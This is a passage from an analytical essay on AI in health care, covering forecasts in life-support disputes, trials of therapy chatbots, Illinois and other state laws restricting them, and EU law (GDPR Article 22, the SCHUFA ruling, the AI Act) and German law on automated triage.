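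In their view, AI could help with each sense by estimating the chance of survival more reliably, predicting the patient's wishes, or comparing cost with expected benefit. None of these would determine how small a chance is too small. People have proposed thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, but a patient who will certainly die without treatment can reasonably want one that works one time in a thousand.

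One of the more practical suggestions is software that could use the medical facts, the prognosis and the patient's goals to draw up a table of where the family and the doctors agree and disagree. It would not need to forecast death. Some disputes rest on a misunderstanding, as when relatives mistake a reflex for a sign of waking up, or a doctor has sounded surer than the evidence allows. Clearing up these misunderstandings would let people focus on their actual disagreements. Similar tools already exist for other disputes, such as a program that has divorcing couples rank the things they are disputing and then looks for a division that both might accept. Critics say that such programs reduce feelings to arithmetic, which would be a much more serious fault in decisions about life support than in dividing property.

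AI forecasts also pose risks specific to futility disputes. A forecast that differs from the doctor's adds a third opinion to the disagreement between doctor and family. A model whose output can't be explained is a particular problem here, because families often distrust the hospital when they can't find out the real reason for stopping treatment. Like the philosopher Alex John London, Prince and colleagues nevertheless think that accuracy can sometimes matter more than explainability, and they point out that doctors' own judgements can be just as hard to explain. They sensibly require AI to be at least as accurate as the alternatives, but hospitals that stop treatment because of forecasts will struggle to find out whether a model meets this condition, for the reasons given in the example of the 100 patients.

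Prince and colleagues argue that AI should help patients, doctors and ethics committees to deliberate, while doctors or courts "must retain the final responsibility" for decisions about life and death. How much this protects patients depends on the hospital. They also write that the more accurate model might have the most influence in institutions that give priority to medical opinion. A doctor there could sign every decision but rarely depart from the model's forecast.

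The law may add to the pressure. Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, expect that when a doctor overrides an AI recommendation and the patient comes to harm, the override will be scrutinised, although courts had not yet tested this. In most of medicine that scrutiny might make doctors usefully careful, but in intensive care its effect is uneven. A doctor who continues treatment against a poor forecast may have to justify an expensive and visible failure, while a doctor who follows the forecast and stops will almost never be shown to have been wrong.

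## Psychotherapy by chatbot and the laws that restrict it

Psychotherapy, unlike ventilator care, treats patients by talking with them, so if the proportionality principle reserves any encounter for people, it should be this one. Weizenbaum opposed using computers as therapists even if they became good at it. Some chatbots now seem fairly good at parts of the work, and Illinois has made it illegal to offer them as therapists.

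### How a therapy chatbot differs from ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a general chatbot. Users can discuss almost anything with it at any hour, including a divorce, and they direct the conversation. A therapy chatbot usually runs on a similar language model, but its developers adapt it to a particular kind of therapy and add some response to signs of danger.

ChatMind, for example, uses solution-focused therapy. In sessions of about 10 or 30 minutes, it asks what the problem is and what the user hopes for, then steers the conversation towards a small step that would improve things. If the user mentions suicide or self-harm, it directs them to a national helpline.

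Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared the therapy chatbot ChatMind with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 147 adults to nine ChatMind sessions over three weeks, nine chats with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, or a control group that received neither. Both chatbot groups improved more than the control group on a standard depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure.

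This was a small pilot, and only 39 per cent of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group, so a larger trial might find a difference. Until one does, the best reason to prefer a therapy chatbot is how it responds when a user is in danger.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing Therabot in 2019. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the work took more than 100,000 hours, and the team trained the model on mental health dialogues selected by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it with 210 American adults, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating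 disorder. The trial gave 106 of them the app and put 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day, and for another four they could use it without prompts.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among users of the chatbot Therabot, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent in those with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent in the eating disorder group. Users spent about six hours with Therabot, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions. They rated their therapeutic alliance with it (the trust and collaboration between patient and therapist) about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

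The trial tested a chatbot with a clinical team watching it. If a user wrote about suicide, Therabot displayed a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line. The researchers also checked the conversations and stood ready to step in if a user was in danger or the chatbot replied badly, which did not happen often. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning about users in crisis.

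A waiting list shows roughly how people would have fared without the app, but not whether the conversations helped, because Therabot's users also got daily prompts, attention and the hope that comes with starting treatment. It also doesn't show how well a therapist would have done. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, called the results comparable to outpatient therapy, but that comparison relies on patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill.

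A Swedish trial from October 2026 shows how comparison with a waiting list can exaggerate a treatment's benefit. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), most of the 263 participants took a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and face what they fear. Some also got weekly written feedback on their exercises. Participants started at about 40 on a scale from 0 to 68, where higher means more anxious. After nine weeks, scores were 40.0 on the waiting list, 26.2 for those who took the course with feedback and 24.4 for those who took it without. Many of those without feedback never returned the final questionnaire, so feedback may still have some value. But a chatbot that added nothing to a good workbook could look very effective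 when compared with a waiting list.

### Chatbots against human therapists

The Swedish trial also compared AI feedback with feedback from people. A language model drafted half of the feedback, which a licensed psychologist then checked. Thirteen therapists, ten of them students near the end of their training, wrote the other half. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided beforehand to count the AI feedback as no worse if it was at most 3.32 points behind. The best estimate was 1.15 points behind, but plausible values ranged from 3.62 points ahead to 5.91 behind, so the result was inconclusive. They had planned for 480 participants and got little more than half that number. Even a full sample would have revealed little about therapists, because neither kind of feedback was clearly better than none.

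The psychologist who checked the AI's drafts changed none of them. The drafts may all have been good, but, as with the nurses who used TriageGO, agreement alone does not show how carefully the psychologist checked them.

In a larger trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, Kai's users improved by 2.17 points more than the students in group therapy. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9 per cent of Kai's users fell below that level, compared with 14.4 per cent in group therapy and 9.8 per cent on the waiting list, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani,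 PhD*.

The group therapy was a weak comparison, so this is limited evidence that a chatbot treats anxiety better than psychologists do. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, points out that the group therapy did not reduce anxiety significantly more than the waiting list did. Shoshani suggests that one group session a week may have been too little for some students during a long period of national stress. Kai did no better than group therapy on depression after adjustment, and the three groups did not differ on post-traumatic stress. Shoshani, who is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, interprets the result cautiously and does not describe it as showing that AI is better than therapy.

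Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, told everyone in treatment that their therapist was an AI, to try to remove the effect of knowing who was on the other end. Thirty young adults in China chatted with an AI built on GPT-3.5, and thirty others chatted with trained undergraduates posing as one. After four weeks, neither group was clearly less anxious than thirty people who had received no treatment. However, participants who chatted with the students rated their therapist as more beneficial, flexible and supportive than those who chatted with the AI did. Prejudice against machines cannot explain this difference, since both groups thought they were talking to one. Current models converse much better than GPT-3.5, so the gap may have closed.

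A meta-analysis from November 2026, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found more modest average effects. Across ten studies, CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions. Across eight studies, they had no detectable effect on anxiety, which makes Kai's result look exceptional.

So chatbots probably help some people with mild or moderate depression, and perhaps anxiety. None of these trials compared a chatbot with individual therapy from an experienced therapist, which is what most people have in mind when they say therapy should stay human.

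### What the empathy raters saw

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies that compared replies from chatbots and health professionals. In 13 of them, raters found the chatbot significantly more empathic. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Many defenders of human therapy had expected machines to fail at empathy, and a British government review in 2019 called empathy and compassion essential skills that AI could not replicate.

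The raters judged only text, so they could not consider tone of voice or eye contact. Most were clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient. Fourteen of the 15 studies used no validated measure of empathy, and many just asked for a score from 1 to 5. Four drew on Reddit forums, where doctors answer strangers unpaid in their spare time, so comparing those answers with a chatbot's tests the effect of the doctors' limited time as much as the doctors themselves.

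Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of a reply's wording on empathy ratings from the effect of who readers were told had written it. They showed 1,454 Americans a real patient's question with one reply, from either a physician or ChatGPT, and told them, truly or falsely, which had written it. The table gives the average empathy ratings out of 5.

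| | Readers thought a physician wrote it | Readers thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The wording of a reply changed its rating by about one point, and the supposed author changed it by about a third of a point. Readers preferred replies they thought a human had written, but not enough to make up for brusque wording. Independent coders found the physicians' replies far more hurried, with less reassurance and fewer signs of listening. Doctors could fix some of that if they had more time. Readers gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies they believed a physician had written, but a clinic could reproduce that result only by deceiving its patients.

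### Telling a machine what nobody else knows

People sometimes tell a machine things they would not tell a person. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer feared judgement less and showed more sadness than those who believed a human was operating it. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* reports that many of Kai's users also found it easier to open up to software. Therabot's users sometimes wrote more in the middle of the night.

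This is an advantage for the chatbot, because a therapist cannot help with something the client is too ashamed to mention. It is worth much less if the client tells only the chatbot. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) describes both possibilities. It cites a randomised trial of 150 people with newly diagnosed cancer, in which counselling with the help of ChatGPT was associated with lower anxiety and depression. Patients also used ChatGPT to raise concerns they had not mentioned to their clinicians. In a separate survey of 400 people with cancer and their carers, 24 per cent had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69 per cent of those users had not told a doctor.

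Sidiropoulou and colleagues also describe a hypothetical 47-year-old patient with metastatic cancer who talks to a chatbot every night and sometimes tells it that she does not know whether carrying on is worth it. She keeps this from her oncologist, partly to avoid worrying her family, and reveals it only when a psychiatrist assesses her. The chatbot may be the only reason she has put the thought into words, but it may also have delayed her telling someone who could assess her risk of suicide.

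### Whether somebody has to care

If a client feels understood by a chatbot and gets better, it is hard to say what was missing, even if the chatbot felt nothing. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that people who deny empathy to AI because it cannot feel are applying a stricter standard than health care usually does. Clinical definitions mostly require someone to understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding, so a tired, distracted therapist who still finds the right words would meet them.

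The best reply is that concern leads people to act. A therapist who is worried about a client may phone after a missed appointment, or lie awake and realise that last week's advice was wrong. When a patient uses a consumer chatbot, no professional has a duty to notice that the patient is deteriorating or to revisit the advice when the facts change, as Sidiropoulou and colleagues point out, and a disclaimer does not create that duty.

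But a company can employ people who have that duty. Kai has a support team on call day and night, and the software alerts them when it detects acute distress. Much of the argument from answerability therefore supports staffing chatbots properly, but does not show that the client must talk to a person.

Another of Sidiropoulou and colleagues' invented patients has finished treatment for breast cancer and asks a chatbot several times a day whether a pain means the cancer is back. She rewords the question until she gets a comforting answer, feels better briefly, then asks again. She likes the chatbot because it "never gets tired of me". A good therapist would at some point stop reassuring her and help her live with not knowing. A chatbot's patience is also very little evidence against someone's conviction that other people find her unbearable, because a chatbot cannot lose patience. She needs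 to find out that a person who was free to leave has stayed with her.

Whether the help comes from a human matters a great deal in some therapy and hardly at all in the rest. In the Swedish trial, 74 per cent of the people screened thought beforehand that human feedback would be more credible. Yet what participants were told about the source of their feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms or their alliance with whoever wrote it. When the researchers offered at the end to reveal the real source, only about a fifth wanted to know. Someone practising how to speak up in meetings may only want good instructions. "Psychotherapy" covers both kinds of help, so it is too broad a category for a rule about intimate encounters.

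### Harm outside a supervised trial

Outside a trial, there may be nobody reading the messages. Sidiropoulou and colleagues cite a test in which physicians looked for failures in 888 chatbot answers to medical questions. They judged between 21.6 and 43.2 per cent of the answers problematic, depending on the model, and between 5 and 13 per cent unsafe. The questions were chosen to expose faults, and the percentages do not measure how many patients followed the advice.

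A chatbot can also do harm if people like it enough to use it instead of better care. Dolan reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This is a success for a student whose anxiety has gone, but a student with post-traumatic stress, which Kai did not improve, could go years without a treatment that works.

### The Illinois law, clause by clause

In 2025 Illinois decided that the therapist must be a person. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* begins with what licensed professionals may use AI for, provided they take full responsibility for it:

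- **Administrative support:** scheduling, billing, insurance claims and messages about practical arrangements.
- **Supplementary support:** keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress, and finding other services for a client.

Before a therapist records or transcribes a session for AI to process, the client must be told in writing that AI will be used and why, and must consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent after giving it.

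The Act then bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Even a licensed professional may not let AI do any of the following:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering them emotional support or reassurance;
3. produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
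4. detect emotions or mental states.

After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The law exempts religious counselling and peer support, as well as self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

These clauses don't fit the trials well. Nobody could offer Therabot to the public in Illinois as therapy, even with clinicians reading every conversation, because it talks to clients. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states might stop a therapist from using software that detects suicidal messages, which is probably the feature that most deserves to be legal. The Swedish arrangement is harder to classify. A psychologist approved each message, as the third prohibition requires, but the Act otherwise limits AI to work that involves no therapeutic communication.

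A company that runs a general chatbot and never calls it therapy may well escape the ban, although a court would have to settle that. If so, people in Illinois could lose therapy chatbots, which clinicians are likely to supervise, and keep unsupervised general ones. Kuta and colleagues found the two kinds about equally helpful over three weeks.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, passed in 2025, is close to the Illinois law. It forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000, and bars professionals from using AI in direct care but allows it for administrative work. Utah's House Bill 452, passed the same year, instead permits mental health chatbots but requires companies to tell users they are talking to AI, and restricts the sale of users' health information. Utah's approach keeps the help available, but telling users they are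 talking to AI does not help those in crisis.

### People who have no therapist

The obvious objection to a ban is that many people have no other source of help. According to Jacobson, the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Almost three quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23 per cent of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8 per cent in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment.

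Supporters of the Illinois law answer that a shortage of therapists does not justify fake ones. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez compares therapy by chatbot to having serious stomach pain diagnosed by someone with no medical training, or by a chatbot posing as a doctor. People without a therapist also have nobody nearby to notice when a chatbot makes a mistake.

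The comparison is a good argument against products falsely presented as qualified, but a weaker one against a product that has helped people in a randomised trial and is openly presented as software. The waiting list is the right benchmark for somebody who would otherwise get no help, though it was a poor stand-in for a therapist. Even so, the Swedish results suggest that few people have no other option, because a structured self-help course might do as much for some of them at less risk. A sensible law could allow products that have evidence from trials and a human team on call. That would cost money, and it would probably remove most of the therapy apps now on sale.

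### Dividing the work by task

The Illinois law is concerned with who is talking to the client, while Sidiropoulou and colleagues focus on what the conversation does. They are specialists in surgery, cancer medicine, psychiatry and anaesthesia, and their practice statements cover chatbots that patients with breast cancer consult between appointments.

| Area | A chatbot may | It should not |
|---|---|---|
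| Choosing an operation | Explain the general options and help prepare questions | Decide which operations suit this patient, or replace the consent discussion |
| Side effects of treatment | Explain what to watch for and help organise an account of symptoms | Set the threshold for calling the clinic |
| Distress and keeping to treatment | Help name the distress and prepare to talk about it | Become the main source of reassurance in a crisis, or endorse stopping a drug |
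| Recovery | Reinforce routines that a clinician has approved | Give timed or dosed instructions without the relevant findings |

The left-hand uses prepare a patient for care, while the right-hand ones substitute for it. Two more invented patients illustrate the difference. One has a temperature of 38.1 °C ten days after chemotherapy. A chatbot that never asks about her treatment suggests fluids and rest, which would suit most people with a fever, and she reaches hospital eighteen hours later with a life-threatening infection. The other is breathless at night. A chatbot helps her note when the breathlessness started, her temperature and her medicines, then directs her to the emergency cancer line without guessing at a cause, and she rings within the hour.

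Checking only for accuracy would not catch the first mistake. Sidiropoulou and colleagues call it a "pathway error", an exchange that leads to an unsafe action or delay, whether or not anything in it was false. They want clinicians to ask routinely, without disapproval, "Have you asked an AI about this?" If the patient has, the clinician would find out what they concluded and did, check what the chatbot could not have known, and reopen the decision. This is untested expert opinion, written without patients' help.

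The division would be hard to enforce, because a single conversation can move from explaining a word in a pathology report to recommending an operation. It also assumes that patients have a clinic to go back to, and many people who confide in a chatbot about depression do not have one. For patients who do, the division is a better rule than a ban on emotional support. The man deciding about more chemotherapy might tell a chatbot at three in the morning that he is afraid of suffocating. The chatbot could help him turn this into a question for his oncologist, which nobody else had managed to do. But if it soothes him so well that he never asks, she will plan his last months without knowing about his fear.

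## European law on automated medical decisions and triage

The Illinois act restricts AI in therapy and does not cover triage. European Union law has strict rules for software that sorts emergency patients but very few for software that talks to people about their fears. The Illinois pattern fits the proportionality principle better. The EU's rules come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that software makes about a person, and the AI Act, which covers AI systems according to their purpose.

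### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An earlier EU directive contained a version of this rule. According to van Kolfschooten, the European Commission wanted to let people influence decisions about themselves and to stop decision-makers from shifting their responsibility onto a machine.

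As quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the article allows automated decisions in three cases:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

In the first and third cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

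Even if one of the three exceptions applies, an automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent, or for reasons of substantial public interest under a law with suitable safeguards. Nearly every medical decision uses health data, so a contract alone is not enough. A hospital that wanted software to set patients' places in the queue, with no nurse involved, would need either such a law or each patient's explicit consent. Consent works badly in an emergency department because an unconscious patient cannot give it, and a man with chest pain who has nowhere else to go is hardly free to refuse.

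### Three tools under Article 22

EU patients have no specific right to refuse automated medical decisions, so van Kolfschooten examines whether Article 22 of the GDPR could give them one. The provision applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it significantly affects the patient.

The self-adjusting insulin pump would meet these conditions fairly clearly, because nobody else is involved and the dose acts directly on the body. But the right to human intervention would help the wearer little, because the GDPR provides for it only at the end of the process, when the insulin may already be in their blood.

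Software that shows doctors only borderline scans is harder to classify. Van Kolfschooten doubts that partly automated tools count as "solely" automated, but the answer may differ from patient to patient. No doctor sees a scan that the software files as clearly negative. If the software has missed a tumour, that patient has a good argument that Article 22 covers her case, even though the same program sends other women's scans to a doctor.

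A doctor who uses the software that labels skin lesions still makes the diagnosis, so the decision is formally human. However, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, requires meaningful human involvement by someone competent and able to change the result. Van Kolfschooten cites a study in which radiologists reading mammograms were prone to automation bias whatever their level of experience. The same skin software could therefore fall under Article 22 in clinics where doctors defer to the label but not in those where they assess the lesion themselves.

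Van Kolfschooten proposes interpreting Article 22 in light of patients' existing rights to autonomy, confidentiality and physical integrity. This would give patients conditional rights and safeguards while still allowing automated decisions, but it would leave large gaps. Article 22 does not entitle anyone to treatment by a person instead of a machine. Patients may give their point of view, but nobody has to act on it, and software could even handle their objections. Human intervention may not help much either. In one experiment that van Kolfschooten cites, clinicians found it very hard to recognise a systematically biased model, even when shown an explanation of its output.

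### When the score is the decision

In the leading case on Article 22, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

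If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not decided anything. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the Court of Justice rejected this position in December 2023, ruling that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judges' factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

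### A triage score that nurses nearly always follow

Suppose a company calculates a triage score for a hospital, and the nurses nearly always assign the level that matches the score. The score can affect a patient as much as a credit score affects a borrower. A woman with a blocked bowel, for example, may wait for hours because of it. A court could well find that producing the score was the decision, even though a nurse entered the level. Van Kolfschooten takes a similar view of software that advises which patients are eligible for a clinical trial, where a professional makes the final selection.

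Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a passage in which the Court of Justice worried that, in cases with three parties, a score producer could escape the rules by calling its work preparatory. This loophole is less of a concern when a hospital runs its own software and can explain it. It is uncertain whether the ruling extends to that case.

The other complication is that following a recommendation and agreeing with it look the same in the records. Let a be the share of patients for whom nurses would have chosen the tool's level without seeing it, and b the share for whom they choose it after seeing it. If the recommendation never drives a nurse away from the level it suggests, the share of disagreements that the tool wins is

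(b − a) / (1 − a).

In two invented hospitals, nurses assign the recommended level to 97 per cent of patients. In the first, they would have chosen the same level without the tool for 85 per cent, so they follow the tool in 12 of every 15 disagreements, or 80 per cent. In the second, they would have chosen it for 96 per cent, so they follow the tool in only one of every four disagreements. The first hospital draws strongly on the score and the second hardly does. A hospital could find out which it resembles by having nurses record their own level for a sample of patients before they see the recommendation.

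If SCHUFA is applied to triage, a more accurate tool is more likely to come under Article 22, because nurses have good reason to follow it, while a poor tool that everyone ignores stays outside. This makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that somebody can explain and answer for the decision, but whether Article 22 covers a tool does not show whether the tool is safe.

To stay outside Article 22, a hospital would have to give its nurses a real part in the decision, with enough time to look at the patient and the authority to choose a different triage level. Signing off after 1.2 seconds, as reported at the American insurer Cigna, would presumably not be enough.

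### Triage on the high-risk list

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classes certain systems as high-risk and imposes duties on the companies that make them and the organisations that use them. Annex III lists high-risk uses. As quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances.

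Most other medical software is classed as high-risk through device law. The AI Act treats a program as high-risk if it counts as a medical device and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what the Commission thinks the relevant part of Annex III covers. The examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission presented in May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that these guidelines will not be binding even when final.

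| Use of the software | High-risk under this part of Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department | Yes |
| Judging how urgent a message to a mental health crisis service is | Yes |
| Deciding who gets scarce hours of home care from a local authority | Yes |
| Checking claims on a health insurance policy | No |
| Estimating recovery time to manage hospital beds | No |
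| Scheduling medical appointments | No |

The Annex III list is mostly based on how much harm a mistake could do, much as UNESCO's text is. Triage is high-risk because a mistake can kill someone, however impersonal the sorting is. The insurance example fits this reasoning less well, because a private European insurer that used a tool like nH Predict to manage claims might fall outside Annex III, even though refusing to pay for rehabilitation can leave a patient unable to walk.

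A system listed as high-risk under the AI Act stays high-risk when a person is involved in the decision. The Commission counts software as high-risk if it alerts a call-taker to life-threatening calls in the queue, even though the call-taker decides what to do. The GDPR differs greatly on this point, because a decision can fall outside Article 22 if a human takes a meaningful part in it. The AI Act instead makes human oversight one of the duties for high-risk systems.

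Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For triage, context could reasonably include how full the department is, because a false alarm does more harm when every bed is taken. This is the closest EU law comes to the proportionality principle, though it adjusts the amount of oversight and does not reserve any decision for a human. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. But Article 14 is about what the design makes possible, and a design that allows overrides does not ensure that nurses will use them.

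The two routes into the high-risk class also give patients different rights. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but van Kolfschooten notes that it excludes medical devices. The Commission's emergency department example covers only software that makes no clinical assessment. A tool like TriageGO, which uses vital signs to estimate the chance of intensive care or surgery, arguably makes a clinical assessment and so may count as a device. A patient could then have a right to an explanation of a decision based on a simple queue-sorting program but not of one based on a tool like TriageGO, which is more sophisticated and needs more explanation.

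### Rules that do not apply yet

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not apply to any of this software. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for medical devices, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its preamble, the reason was that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

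Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If TriageGO falls under the AI Act through medical device law, its makers have eight months longer to comply than the makers of a simple queue-sorting program. The Act also has a grace period for some systems already in use.

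MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that the industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone, but the final agreement kept medical technologies under the AI Act. Until the delayed AI Act requirements apply, hospitals still have to follow device law and the GDPR. Changes to the GDPR were only proposals in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), so Article 22 is unchanged.

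### The German triage rule

Germany tried to regulate pandemic triage by statute, but its Federal Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2025. The rule governed who would receive intensive care when there was not enough for everyone, so "triage" here means allocation. The case concerned a legal rule rather than software, but it is relevant because one argument for letting algorithms sort patients is that society can settle the values beforehand and in public, as the German parliament had tried to do.

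The story began with a complaint by severely disabled people, who feared that doctors would pass them over during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 the court ruled that the legislature had to protect them. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes in detail. It applied when an infectious disease was at least partly responsible for the shortage:

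- Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty.
- They could not take treatment from one patient to give it to another.
- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

This would have ruled out the ratio that Savulescu and colleagues proposed for rationing ventilators, because the ratio also counts how long a patient will need the machine. It would also have prevented doctors from moving a ventilator to a patient with better prospects, which the same ethicists defend.

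Fourteen emergency and intensive-care doctors, supported by the doctors' association Marburger Bund, complained to the court. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Medical association*, they argued that the rule contradicted their professional self-image and put them in "blatant moral distress". They relied on freedom of conscience and freedom of occupation. The conscience claim failed because the doctors had referred to their work in general and not to specific treatment decisions. The occupation claim succeeded. The court held that freedom of occupation includes a doctor's right to choose the appropriate treatment and how to carry it out, and that section 5c interfered with that freedom.

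Such interference can be lawful if a valid statute authorises it. Section 5c was invalid because the German constitution leaves the matter to the states, not the federal parliament. The majority therefore did not decide whether the rule's content was acceptable. Two of the eight judges dissented.

An editorial in the doctors' journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, *Besser spät als nie* (2025), welcomed the ruling and argued that no law can regulate triage, because each case needs its own careful decision. But the court left the states free to pass similar rules, and its 2021 ruling still obliges legislators to protect disabled patients. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), called on the states to agree quickly on uniform protection. In a reply published by the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin (2025),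 Berlin's government promised to work towards a coordinated rule.

The doctors' objection also applies to ranking software, at least if a hospital expects staff to follow it, because the software fixes the criteria before the doctor meets the patient. Unlike the statute's criteria, the settings of a program that a hospital has bought have usually not gone through a public vote.

### Conversations the law hardly covers

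Article 22 of the GDPR gives little protection to a man who talks to a general chatbot every night while deciding about chemotherapy. He makes the decision himself, though weeks of conversation may have changed what he wants. Article 22 applies to identifiable decisions, but in intimate care much of the influence comes before the decision.

The AI Act does not fill this gap. The Commission's list includes software that judges the urgency of messages to a crisis service, but not ordinary conversation about grief or loneliness. A company that sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression may have to comply with device law, while a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose usually does not, even if people use it for the same thing. Illinois also applies stricter rules to products marketed as therapy. The AI Act requires that people be told they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious,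 which protects them from deception but not from bad advice.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (Mittelstadt, 2021) is a report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It argues that AI changes how patients receive care and from whom, but does not make them any less vulnerable when they seek it. One of the six risks it identifies is a "dilution of the patient's account of well-being". With software between them, doctor and patient may start to discuss health only in terms that a machine can measure, and the doctor may lose the unspoken understanding that comes from dealing with the patient directly. No rule about who makes the final decision would prevent this, because a doctor could make every decision personally and still ask only about what the software can record.

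Mittelstadt thinks AI's effect on the human side of care depends on how a health service uses it. If AI only supports professionals who have a duty to put the patient first, that side of care may change little. If it replaces much of their expertise, the result is harder to predict. Doctors might spend more time face to face with patients, or patients might get cheaper care but see doctors less often. The report predicted that AI would not fully replace human expertise within five years, and described AI that treats patients directly as a distant prospect. Those five years have now passed, and clinics still employ doctors, but many people already take their symptoms and fears to a chatbot without going through a clinic.

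That makes one of the report's legal questions more pressing. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on human rights and medicine, requires health care to meet professional standards, but Mittelstadt could not say whether the same standards would bind the developers of AI systems. An oncologist who reassured the man so well that he never asked about suffocating would have failed him by her profession's standards, but it is much less clear which standards a company would have broken if its chatbot had done the same.

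## What patients and the public want a human to decide

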